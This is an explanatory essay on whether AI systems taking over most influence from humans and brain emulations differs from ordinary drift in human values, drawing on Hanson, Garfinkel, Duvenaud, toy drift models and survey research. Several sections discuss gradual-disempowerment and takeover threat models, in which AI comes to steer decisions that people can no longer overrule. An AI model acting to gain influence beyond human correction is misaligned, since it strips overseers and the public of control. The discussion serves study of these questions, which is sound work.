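# The replacement of humans and emulated minds by other AI, and its relation to value drift

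## The worry and the terms it uses

People who study the long-run future of artificial intelligence disagree about what will happen to human values once machines do most of the world's work. Some fear that AI systems unlike human minds will take over most influence on the future, first from humans and then from any human minds copied into computers. Others answer that human values have always changed, and that a future controlled by AI would be one more case of value drift, which is change in a society's guiding values that its earlier members neither chose nor endorsed. Still others would gladly hand the future to some artificial successors, and mostly argue about which ones.

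A bank illustrates the worry on a small scale. A loan officer reviews applications with advice from a program. The program's forecasts are better than hers and cost a fraction of her salary, so the bank lets it decide the small loans, then the large ones, and keeps her on to sign the forms. Eventually her involvement adds only delay and occasional mistakes. The same happens to her manager, to the regulator who inspects the bank, and to the official who writes the regulator's rules. Nobody seizes power, and each step saves money. But the businesses that open in the town, and so the kind of town it becomes, now depend on the programs' goals.

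David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects something much like the signature example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said people will come to think it irresponsible to involve humans in important decisions once machines are the better alternative. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, granted that economists have good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take a long time, since machines might have to far exceed human ability before people cannot find work at all. But Wiblin thought this only delayed the problem, because at some point a machine may do everything a person can do for less than it costs to feed the person. According to Wiblin's written summary, Duvenaud's personal estimate is a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be gone by 2100.

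People also fear a sudden takeover by a single hostile system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups this with the slow route because humans lose control for good in both. The paper also uses the phrase "replacement doctrine" for a much milder forecast, in which AI automates a large share of human tasks and civilisation carries on. In the dispute about values, "replacement" has a stronger meaning, which is that most influence passes from one kind of agent to another, whether or not the first kind dies out.

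### Values, influence and alignment

An agent's values are what it aims at for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else. A nurse takes extra shifts to pay for her daughter's piano lessons, but would drop the shifts if a neighbour offered the lessons free. The shifts and the money are means, and her daughter's happiness (or perhaps the music) is the end. Research on decision-making makes a similar distinction. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes work which suggests that people may represent both the expected usefulness of an action and the intrinsic reward of an outcome.

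The distinction between ends and means matters for AI because agents with very different ends often want the same means. Money, information and a good reputation are useful to nearly everyone, so a bank whose AI program earns all three still knows little about what the program would do with them if nobody could switch it off.

Influence is the degree to which an agent's values shape what happens, through wealth, work, office, force or persuasion. A landlord who owns half the high street has more say over which shops open there than any of his tenants, though each of them has one vote. Influence is therefore separate from headcount or comfort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catalogue of ways AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, allows for a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation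 goes. It scores human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective), and counts a loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

That second condition excludes ordinary delegation from the worry. A family that hires a gardener still controls the garden, since they can change his instructions or fire him. The loan officer's bank also keeps control as long as its directors can overrule the program and would know when to. The 0-to-1 scale has two limits, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. Somebody has to judge which forms of influence count, and a single number doesn't show how that influence is divided among people, so a world in which ten people direct all the machines could score well.

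Alignment means making an AI try to do what the people it works for want. An assistant told to clear an inbox, for example, could answer the messages or delete them, but its owner meant only the first. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that achieving alignment would not remove the whole worry. Even if AI systems behave "roughly as their users intend", he writes, people could still end up with unusually little influence over their own lives, or unusually unhappy with the world around them. He draws a comparison with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which failed for political reasons that better reactor design would not have fixed. In the bank example, every program might do what its own employer wanted while competition between the employers produced a town that none of them wanted.

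### Emulations and other AI

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". If technicians scanned the loan officer's brain and ran the model on the bank's computers, the em would know her clients by name, dislike the same colleague, and worry about the same daughter.

Plenty of software could imitate a person without being an emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that a simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would reproduce her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would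 most likely make something up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

Other AI is any artificial intelligence that engineers build without copying a human brain. This includes today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing but don't copy the brains that produced it.

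Emulations are relevant to the worry because they are machines with human values. They help separate two fears that usually occur together, that humans will be replaced and that human values will be lost. Suppose the loan officer at the bank loses her job, either to her own em or to a distant descendant of today's language models. Someone who minds both cases equally cares about biology, or about flesh-and-blood people keeping their place. If they mind only the second, they care about values, and would accept a change of hardware if it preserved what people care about.

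The test is imperfect. Emulation gives an em a human starting point, but that starting point is the values of one person, so much depends on whom the technicians scan. Even a million copies of that person would all start with the same values. Ems could also change. Hanson expects them to inherit human plasticity (how wide a range of values a kind of mind can come to hold) and perhaps to increase it by directly altering their brains. His book *The Age of Em* forecasts a society of such minds at length, and Garfinkel remarks that this society has many features that most people alive today would not endorse.

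Some people also hope that copying the human brain could help with alignment. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for the research, AI systems modelled on the human brain, whose behaviour might be easier to align with human values. The blog essay *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests that a digital human might deal with the alignment problem very well, if somebody could make one in time. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who spent a year on the question recalls starting with much the same idea, but is now less certain of it because AI has developed so fast.

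In fact, other AI has come first. Ordinary offices already use it, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling all 86 billion human neurons as still "out of reach". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* disputed even the claim, made in posts in March 2026, that a fruit fly had been uploaded.

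### The dispute and the four premises

Hanson is the best-known defender of the calmer view. In a 2018 blog post he wrote that he expects machines to outcompete humans for jobs, but does not see how that "greatly increases the problem of value drift", since human culture can already lead people to a very wide range of values. Garfinkel replied that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI need not have them, so anyone who fears future agents with very different and bad values has good reason to focus on AI first. Another participant in the thread had the impression that humans of 150,000 years ago, humans now and even Hanson's ems are not so far apart on some absolute scale, though nobody there proposed a way to measure the distance. Hanson's position has stayed much the same. In a later post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he asks people to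 accept from digital minds roughly the kind and degree of change that biological humans would have gone through without them. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that he is thinking of AIs that start out somewhat human-like and keep many human traits into the distant future, so a reader who doubts that AIs will start out that way has much less reason to share his calm.

The worry itself comes apart into four premises, and it needs all of them:

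1. AI will be more competitive than humans, and than emulations. It will do the work, including the work of making decisions, better or for less.
2. Influence follows competitiveness.
3. The values of AI will be further from ours than our descendants' values would have been.
4. That distance is a loss.

The first two premises together amount to the claim that replacement will happen. They are separate, though people often conflate them. Many people have influence without being good at their jobs, or without having a job at all. For example, a retired founder who still holds the shares can dismiss the capable manager who runs the firm. The second premise therefore requires that people who no longer contribute lose their ownership and positions of authority, or that these become formalities like the loan officer's signature.

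One argument that they would be lost concerns the state. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a new tax on AI use, argues that governments respond to their citizens because growth depends on them, and that a government living off AI taxes would lose this incentive, much like states that live off oil. The paper inaccurately lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. A state can also look after people for reasons other than their usefulness. But the incentive is real, and citizens who pay no tax and staff no army have less bargaining power.

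The premises could also hold if AI works alongside humans. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in daily life, suggests that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams consistently produce something different from what people would have produced alone, and win because they are faster, then economically and culturally important work moves away from human values even though humans still take part in all of it. In this version, the first three premises start to come true together, and it would be hard to say in which year influence shifted.

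The third premise compares AI's values with those of our descendants. Showing that AI would have strange values does not establish it, because our great-great-grandchildren may have strange values too. The comparison depends on value distance, which is how far one set of values is from another, judged by how poorly a world run on the second would serve the first. If both futures would serve present values equally badly, AI gives someone already worried about drift no reason to be more or less worried. Hanson readily accepts the first premise but rejects this one.

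The fourth is in one sense true by definition. A distant set of values is one that serves ours poorly, so a world run on it is worse by our values. How much authority our values have is an open question. Hanson has accused people who warn about AI risk of "othering" the AIs, that is, of substituting a general fear of the different for an argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the charge seriously in his essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. Garfinkel agrees that AI could open up possibilities that people today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise have chosen, but adds that the same was true of agriculture by the values of hunter-gatherers. Farming brought states, slavery, epidemics and stricter hierarchies, and nobody at the time decided on any of it. A forager who foresaw all this might well have called it a catastrophe, yet few of the farmers' descendants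 would undo it for that reason.

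## What value drift is and how far values can move

The worry about AI rests on a comparison with how human values would have changed anyway, so assessing it requires some account of how values change and how far they could move. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *value drift* applies the term to any change in the values of a person or a community, including changes that come from growing wiser. Since few people object to those, the narrower sense, which excludes changes that the earlier self or society endorsed, suits the worry better.

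A single person's values can drift. A doctor goes into medicine to treat the poor and seeks her colleagues' approval because her clinic needs their referrals. At fifty, she finds that she works mostly for their approval. She never chose this change, and the prospect would have dismayed her at twenty-five. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this process intrinsification, in which a goal first pursued as a means becomes an end.

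Adults' values don't seem to move very far, though. Psychologists who follow the same people for years find their values fairly stable, and *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports something similar in simulation. The researchers gave language models the value profiles of survey respondents, had these personas hold repeated conversations, and checked whether each persona's position had shifted since its first two conversations. By the more lenient of their two criteria, between 0.8% and 2.4% of personas had drifted, depending on the model. Conversations between chatbots are poor evidence about human lives, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They also found that the spread of values across the simulated population was distorted, even though few personas had drifted.

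Values can also drift along a line of descent, which is a chain of people or institutions that each take over from the last, such as a family, a monastic order or the successive directors of a charity. Suppose a charity's founder wants to feed children, and each successor likes research a little more than the previous director did. After five directors the charity feeds nobody, even though no director's own values ever changed.

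A society's values are those that guide its laws, customs and institutions. They depend on who has influence as well as on what people want, so they can shift when a new group gets the vote or when one group has more children than its neighbours.

### Beliefs, circumstances and reflection

Many changes look like value drift but aren't. In *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values can change, Ammann (2023) describes someone who wants a yellow box near him because he likes chocolates and believes there are some inside. When he learns that the box is empty, he loses interest in it, but only his belief has changed, and he likes chocolate as much as before. Ammann also excludes forced behaviour, such as a man doing something at gunpoint that he would otherwise refuse to do, because his circumstances have changed rather than his values.

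Hanson concluded in a talk that values change, both within lifetimes and between ancestors and descendants, according to the notes in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*. He also discussed whether every apparent change of values could be explained as a change in the means to a few fixed ends. Decision theory treats values as fixed and lets only beliefs change, which is why the idea of drift sounds so alarming. But people often use the word "values" more loosely, for example to mean the symbols that hold a faction together, and we still get hungry and sleepy as our ancestors did.

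Ammann argues against fixed ends on the grounds that nobody is born with a complete model of the world, so people keep meeting things they have no attitude toward, and any attitude they then form is new. She also requires that the person could have gone another way. A child who hates all violence might grow up to be a pacifist or might come to believe in a strong state with a monopoly on force, and the early feeling doesn't determine which. A defender of fixed ends can answer that both adults want less violence and disagree only about the means. That seems a fair reply to this example, but it works less well for her example of a child who wants to be a vet because she cares about animals and ends up caring about the violin.

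Reflection is harder to separate from drift, because it also changes values. In Ammann's example, Clara thinks that honesty means never knowingly saying anything false, and later decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. If a friend had suggested this to her earlier, she would probably have agreed, so the change counts as reflection rather than drift.

A person's values have not moved if she would go back to her old conduct once the old facts and circumstances returned. If she wouldn't, her values have moved, but she has drifted only if her earlier self would not have accepted the way they moved.

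### Duelling, slavery and a conversion

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister of Britain, fought a duel with an earl who had insulted him in print. By the middle of the century British gentlemen had mostly given up duelling. Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* uses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's list of ways in which a society's values can change, and the decline of honour could fit several of them. People may have abandoned honour, kept it but ranked it below staying alive, or changed the standard for having it, so that a gentleman now showed his honour by paying his debts.

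A man who stopped dueling only because he feared a murder charge had changed his conduct but not his values. His grandson, who found dueling ridiculous, had different values, and Wellington's generation would probably not have endorsed his view. The end of dueling looks like value drift, though fear of the law played some part at the start.

The abolition of slavery involved more than one kind of change. Many abolitionists already prized liberty and extended it to people they had left out, which Rescher calls redeployment. Where they did so after reading accounts of the slave ships, part of the change was in their beliefs and part came from reflection. But enslaved people had objected to slavery all along. When Parliament voted in 1833 to end it in most of the British Empire, it paid the owners £20 million, which suggests that many of them had not changed their minds. Much of abolition was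 therefore a change in whose values counted. Whether to call it drift depends on whom one asks, since the planters never endorsed the change and the people they enslaved would have endorsed it at any time.

John Newton, an English sailor, dated his religious conversion to a storm in 1748. He captained slave ships for several years afterwards and did not denounce the trade in print until 1788, when he was a clergyman. The young Newton was a notorious blasphemer who would have jeered at the clergyman he became, so the conversion counts as drift, although the older Newton saw it as a rescue. Converts nearly always approve of their conversion afterwards, but their approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because they judge it by the values they converted to.

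Some conversions are unlike Newton's, and Ammann draws on two philosophers to discuss them. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent or nearly dying, which change people in ways they can't foresee, so they may have no clear judgment of the change beforehand. Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, in which someone tries to acquire a value she can only partly grasp. A woman who attends services hoping to gain a faith she doesn't yet feel has chosen that change, so it would be odd to call it drift if it comes.

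### A random walk, and a walk with a pull

In his 2018 post on value drift, Hanson explains what happens in any region of space and time by the preferences of the actors who can affect it, the power each of them has, and the constraints of the universe. He separates preferences from power because a change in either can change a law. Slavery, for example, could be abolished because people turned against it or because its opponents gained power. Hanson claims that the history of values looks like a random walk, with "no obvious limit" to how far they can drift.

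A random walk is a path on which the direction of each step is unrelated to the steps before it. To picture this for values, *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* treats every possible value system as a point in a space where similar systems lie close together. Suppose that each generation moves a society's values by a typical distance of 1. Because the directions are unrelated, some steps partly undo others, and the squares of the distances add up rather than the distances themselves. After *n* generations the typical distance is therefore √*n*, which keeps growing but more and more slowly. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, values are typically 10 steps from where they began, compared with 100 if every generation had moved the same way.

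Suppose that human nature pulls values back toward some natural centre, so that each generation loses 10% of its distance from that centre and then takes a random step of size 1. On average, the squared distance becomes 0.81 times what it was, plus 1. It levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 2.3.

| Generations | Years, at 25 each | Distance, random walk | Distance, 10% pull-back |
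|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 250 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 625 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10.0 | 2.3 |

These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured how far values move in a generation or how strongly human nature pulls them back, and the result is sensitive to the strength of that pull. With a pull of 1%, values would drift to a distance of about 7 before levelling off. Distance in such a space is also a crude measure of how different two sets of values are. A society that stopped caring about animals and changed in no other way would have moved only a short distance, but an animal lover from the previous generation might find the result unbearable.

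Steps can also vary in size. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the social conditions that a society's values have to suit as a random walk, with small steps for slow changes, such as an ageing population, and occasional large shocks. A single shock of size 10 would move the walk as far as 100 ordinary generations do.

A reader of Hanson's post asked how many dimensions the space of values has. In one or two dimensions, a random walk eventually returns to where it started. In three, as the mathematician George Pólya showed, it has only about a one in three chance of returning, and the chance falls further with more dimensions. Human values surely vary in more than three ways, so if they move by a free random walk, our descendants' values are unlikely to return to ours by chance.

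We can't distinguish the two models using recent history, because international surveys of values have existed for only about two generations, and the models predict almost the same distance over that time. Older history might help. If values follow a free random walk, a society from 2,500 years ago should differ from ours about three times as much as one from 250 years ago does. If human nature pulls values toward a centre with a strength of 10%, and all three societies are already scattered around that centre, the older society should differ from ours only about a quarter more than the later one does.

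Some evidence supports the idea of a pull. Readers of the *Iliad* still understand why Priam kisses the hands of his son's killer to get the body back. Societies with no contact between them have favoured kin, honoured guests and punished cheats. The American Red Scare of 1947–57, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives as an example of drifting social values, faded after about ten years, though much of it was a change in beliefs about how many communists there were, rather than in values. Other evidence counts against a pull. People accepted slavery for thousands of years across most of the world, and the reversal of that view has lasted. Human sacrifice was once a solemn duty in several civilisations. Perhaps love of one's children never changes much, while religious and political values can change almost without limit.

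People can also easily see a trend in values where there is none. The essay *narrowing circle* examines the belief that people's moral concern has steadily widened. It raises the possibility that this apparent progress comes from omitted cases, and that the real pattern is a random walk or a cycle. People today judge the past by their own standards of evidence and their own ideas of which beings exist, so they can overlook whole groups that their ancestors cared about. Even a random walk would look like progress to people who judge it by the values they ended up with.

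The choice of model matters to anyone who must choose between acting now and leaving a decision to successors. *A model of value drift* summarizes a master's thesis in economics in which each generation can either make an irreversible decision or pass it on to the next, which will know more but want something different. Its example is a government that could invest now in a promising climate technology, or wait for better research and risk losing the next election to a party that doesn't care about the climate.

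Suppose, as a simplification, that each generation of learning removes 0.5 from the squared error of the decision, while drift adds the squared distance from the models above. On a free random walk, drift adds 1 per generation, so waiting always makes the decision worse. With the pull-back, the error from drift levels off at 5.3 while the gains from learning keep adding up, so from the ninth generation onwards waiting is better than deciding immediately. The thesis adds that each generation would be happy to delegate the decision once, but so would the next, and the decision could come much later than the early generations want. Some of them therefore decide too soon, to stop later generations from putting it off.

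### Whether reflection would bring values together

Some people think that reflection, given enough information and time, would also lead humans to converge on the values they truly hold. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky based a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition on a similar hope. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

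On this view, a value system is like a rule that turns beliefs about the world into particular attitudes. Two people who share the rule can still disagree if one of them is misinformed. Much apparent drift would then be factual error, and descendants who seemed to have terrible values might only have bad information.

In a comment on the 2018 post, a reader of Hanson's blog objected that this assumes values depend only on information. The reader argued that values also depend on whether someone is rich or poor, of high or low status, angry or calm, working or relaxing, and that these differences would remain after everyone had heard every argument. The reader asked which of these conditions produces the true values, and why.

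People do judge better in some conditions than in others. A man who shouts at his son usually prefers his calmer judgement an hour later, and when he is calm he doesn't wish he were angrier. It is harder to say whether people judge better when rich or when poor. Someone who has been both may think that poverty made him petty, or that money made him callous, and both could be true. The objection therefore seems to defeat the claim that information alone would produce agreement, though people might still come to agree on a lot.

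Consistency could help draw people's values together. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation between Hanson and Callard, Hanson suggests that people who find their choices inconsistent at least have somewhere to start doubting their values. But he allows that someone could call her values context-dependent and see nothing wrong with wanting the blue pen today and the red one tomorrow. Callard replies that this depends on whether one values consistency. If she is right, consistency draws together the values of only those people who already care about being consistent.

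In practice, values do not change as they would under ideal reflection. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, writes that reason is not the main cause of today's rapid changes in cultural norms. Even if humans would converge on the same values after ten thousand years of careful thought, their actual descendants could still end up with any values.

### Technology as the driver

Garfinkel doubts that value drift explains much of long-run history. He thinks technology and economics have driven most of the change, and values have largely followed. To a significant degree, people became less egalitarian and more in favour of slavery after they took up farming, so those attitudes don't explain why they took it up. He thinks the available technology makes some kinds of society more likely to emerge and last.

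The historian Ian Morris argues similarly in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *#134* that people who cling to values that limit economic growth lose wealth and power to more productive neighbours, and that societies that do so risk conquest.

If Garfinkel and Morris are right, the pull-back model needs a moving centre. Values would stay within a few steps of whatever suits the current technology, but they could move any distance as the technology changed. A steady push also moves values much further than random steps of the same size. A push of 0.1 per generation in the same direction adds up to 10 over 100 generations, which is as far as the free random walk typically goes with steps ten times as large.

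One participant in Garfinkel's discussion raised vegetarianism as a counterexample. For centuries it has been much more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are closer to India's. The difference matters because factory farming may be one of the larger sources of suffering that humans cause. Garfinkel called it a good example and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years. So chance differences between cultures can be large and long-lasting.

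He still thinks that technology has the larger effect over long enough periods. The average society of 1000 AD was very different from that of 10,000 BC, and he guesses that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change. He offers this as an intuition, and it seems hard to check. He also allows that random drift might matter more if selection between societies becomes much weaker in future.

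### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson now believes that selection between cultures has already become much weaker, and much of his recent work is about the resulting problem, which he calls cultural drift. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he explains that some changes follow a programme that evolved long ago, as when animals behave differently in a crowd, and others happen because one culture outcompetes another. He counts all other changes as drift, whether or not anyone endorses them.

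In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving a car. A driver stays on the road only if her speed, the bends in the road and the delay in her reactions all stay within certain limits. Cultural evolution likewise needs enough variety among cultures, and enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in the environment and with drift. Three hundred years ago it had both, because the world contained hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one went wrong, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and its neighbours replaced it. Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, he thinks, into a single culture of the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people treat activists who overturn old norms as heroes.

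Hanson uses companies as small-scale evidence. Managers have a lot of money at stake and can hire and fire almost anyone, yet company cultures usually get worse with time. Hanson and his host estimate that perhaps a third of attempts to turn a company round succeed. Industry improves mostly because good companies replace bad ones. A civilisation has weaker managers and almost no competitors. The comparison is suggestive, but a civilisation also has far more people looking for its faults than a company does, and much longer to correct them.

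Drift in Hanson's sense includes both a random walk and a pull back towards human nature. In *Culture-Oriented History* he argues that well-adapted cultures take up a tiny part of the space of possible cultures, so a culture that starts in a good spot and moves at random will probably end up somewhere worse. He regards Hitler's rise and Germany's defeat as fairly random events, and so thinks most of the cultural change that followed from the war was random too. The pull exists, he thinks, because selection once pushed people away from human nature, and the pressures that turned foragers into farmers are now relaxing. People may be returning to forager habits, with more leisure, travel, promiscuity and democracy, and less war, religion and self-control. Some people may not mind this change, especially if they like democracy. The pull would be stronger in rich and peaceful times, when those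 pressures are weaker.

A reader of *Culture-Oriented History* doubted that evolutionary language applies to a world with ten or twenty large cultures, since selection is a statistical process and needs large numbers. The reader thought it would be more honest to say which qualities make a civilisation strong and judge by those. Several of Hanson's examples of decline, such as over-regulation and too much spending on schools and medicine, do look like judgements of that kind. Falling fertility is his best case, because a culture whose members don't replace themselves is failing by any evolutionary standard. His answer to people who don't care whether their culture is adaptive is that maladaptive lineages disappear, which would defeat any hope of achieving something through distant descendants.

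He sees few good remedies. Splitting the world into many isolated cultures would slow innovation, and nobody wants more war or disease. He expects that human-level AI or ems would live near subsistence, but would add to the selection of cultures only if they were free to develop their own, independently of ours.

If nothing changes, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, while small, very fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim keep doubling every twenty years. Fifteen doublings, which would take three centuries, would turn 300,000 people into almost ten billion. To sustain this growth, the groups would have to find enough land and keep their children in the faith, and Hanson thinks they would eventually grow rich and their values would begin to drift too. Even so, his forecast is that most of the world's people will come to hold values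 that few hold today, without AI playing any part.

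## What replacement is and how it differs from drift

If Hanson is right about the Amish and the Haredim, the values that guide the world could change almost completely without anybody changing their mind, because influence would pass to people who already hold different values. The fear about AI is that influence would pass in the same way to AIs with different values, rather than to other people.

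Replacement is about who shapes events, while drift is about the values that guide them, so one development can involve both. If AI systems with strange values came to run the economy without anyone wanting it, they would have replaced humans, and society's values would also have drifted. People who call AI one more case of drift are therefore right in a broad sense, but that doesn't settle whether this case would be worse than the others.

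Headcount is a poor guide to replacement. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed most of India's nearly 300 million people. Indians still made up almost the whole population but had little say over the country's laws or wars. Conversely, a company that runs a million copies of a translation program has given up no influence if every copy does only what the company wants.

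### Extinction, survival and handover

Human extinction would end human influence, but it is not replacement unless something else takes over that influence. If a plague killed everyone tomorrow, machines couldn't take over, because they can't yet keep their own power stations running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill all of them. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore needs a separate argument for why nobody would adapt or hold out.

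People could also survive without influence. The same paper describes how this could happen without a disaster. AI takes over important decisions, people gradually lose the ability to direct events, and finally they have no realistic way to regain it. For example, a city council that lets a program set its bus timetable may always keep the right to overrule it, but that right is much less useful if the last planner retired ten years ago and the schedule is now too complicated for anyone to follow.

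Some people would hand over influence deliberately. Daniel Faggella, in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, interviews Hanson for a series about how humanity should define and create a "worthy successor". A voluntary handover could leave people comfortably retired, or it could end in extinction if they also chose to have no more children. It would rarely be voluntary for everyone. A majority of living adults might vote for it, but they would also be giving away the influence of those who voted against it, and the influence children would have gained when they grew up.

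### Splitting a change in values into two parts

A weighted average can separate the effect of replacement from that of drift within each group. Each group gets a closeness score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a world run on the group's values would serve present values perfectly. The weights are the groups' shares of influence. The figures below are invented.

| | Influence at first | Closeness at first | Influence later | Closeness later |
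|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90% | 0.90 | 20% | 0.85 |
| AI | 10% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | | 0.86 | | 0.57 |

The average falls by 0.29. Write *s* for a group's share of influence and *c* for its closeness at first, and *s′* and *c′* for the same quantities later. Then, summing over the groups:

change in average = Σ *s*(*c′* − *c*) + Σ (*s′* − *s*)*c′*

The left-hand sum covers change within each group. Humans begin with 90% of influence and their closeness falls by 0.05, so drift among humans accounts for 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of the fall. The AI systems don't change. The right-hand sum covers the change in shares. Humans lose 70% of influence to AI systems whose closeness is 0.35 lower than that of humans after the drift, so replacement accounts for 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, or about 84% of the fall.

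This split depends slightly on the order of counting. If we count the transfer of influence before the drift, replacement accounts for 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and drift applies only to the 20% of influence that humans still have, so it accounts for 0.01. No fact about the world makes one order correct. Replacement causes most of the fall either way, but with other numbers the order could matter more.

Suppose instead that the AI systems had a closeness of 0.85, the same as the later humans. Moving 70% of influence to them would then not lower the average, although AI would have replaced humans just as thoroughly. Or suppose that humans kept their 90% of influence, but their closeness drifted from 0.90 to about 0.58. The average would again fall to 0.57, without any replacement. The arithmetic can't settle the dispute between Hanson and the people who fear AI, because they mostly disagree about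 which numbers to use.

Once humans have little influence, changes in their values hardly affect the world. In the example, if the later humans drifted by a further 0.1, the average would move by only 0.02. In an online argument about drift, one participant asked how culture wars among humans could change anything once somebody else had the computing power and the superior weapons.

An average also leaves out what a given share of influence can protect and how well each value is served. Influence often works by thresholds, as when an owner with 51% of a company's shares outvotes everyone else. A 20% share of influence might therefore protect the things people care about most, or it might protect nothing. A closeness of 0.57 could describe a world that serves all our values moderately well, or one that serves most of them perfectly and violates the rest.

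### How much human drift is turnover

The table treats humans as one group, which affects how much of the fall counts as drift. Suppose no person in the example changes her values. At first every adult has a closeness of 0.9. Later, half of human influence belongs to younger people with a closeness of 0.8, so the human average is 0.85. If we divide humans by generation, the drift of 0.045 becomes a change in shares, and the whole fall of 0.29 comes from newcomers replacing earlier agents.

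In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) use this example to ask whether such changes happen because people change their minds or because they die and younger people with other views take their place.

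The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a way to separate these explanations even when a survey questions different people each time. His method estimates how much an opinion changes each year among people born in the same year, and how much it differs between people born earlier and later. Suppose approval of something is half a percentage point higher for each later year of birth. If the average adult's birth year moves forward 18 years over two decades, turnover adds nine points. If approval rose twelve points in total, the other three came from people changing their minds.

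Firebaugh found that turnover and individual change both contributed substantially to Americans' move away from traditional views of gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Turnover contributed steadily, while the contribution of individual change was erratic from survey to survey.

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so they can show more directly whether anyone's mind has changed for good. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from panels that the General Social Survey ran between 2006 and 2014, in which each person was interviewed three times over four years. If changes of mind last, a person's second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If her answers only waver around a settled disposition, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

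Kiley and Vaisey measured this with a number, φ, which is 0.5 when the two earlier answers predict equally well and rises towards 1 as the second answer becomes more informative. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. About 40% of the questions gave no evidence of lasting change.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again the third time. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds in a lasting way. The figure was also below 1% on most other questions, and it never exceeded 5%.

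The lasting changes sometimes came mainly from young people. On a few questions, including political views and whether people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. But most questions showed no clear age pattern, and on eight questions older people changed more.

Opinions on gay rights are the main exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, while leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legal marijuana also rose a lot in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to turnover. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, apply Firebaugh's method to the answers of 39,772 Americans between 1973 and 2018. They note that earlier research had found individual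 change to be much more important than turnover. They also explain that turnover works gradually, whereas individual change can transform opinion across most of a population within a few years.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same 183 questions with a different statistical method. They treated each panel separately, giving 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Lasting change fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, and had a gun at home. The gun result is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, so a change in the answer should last.

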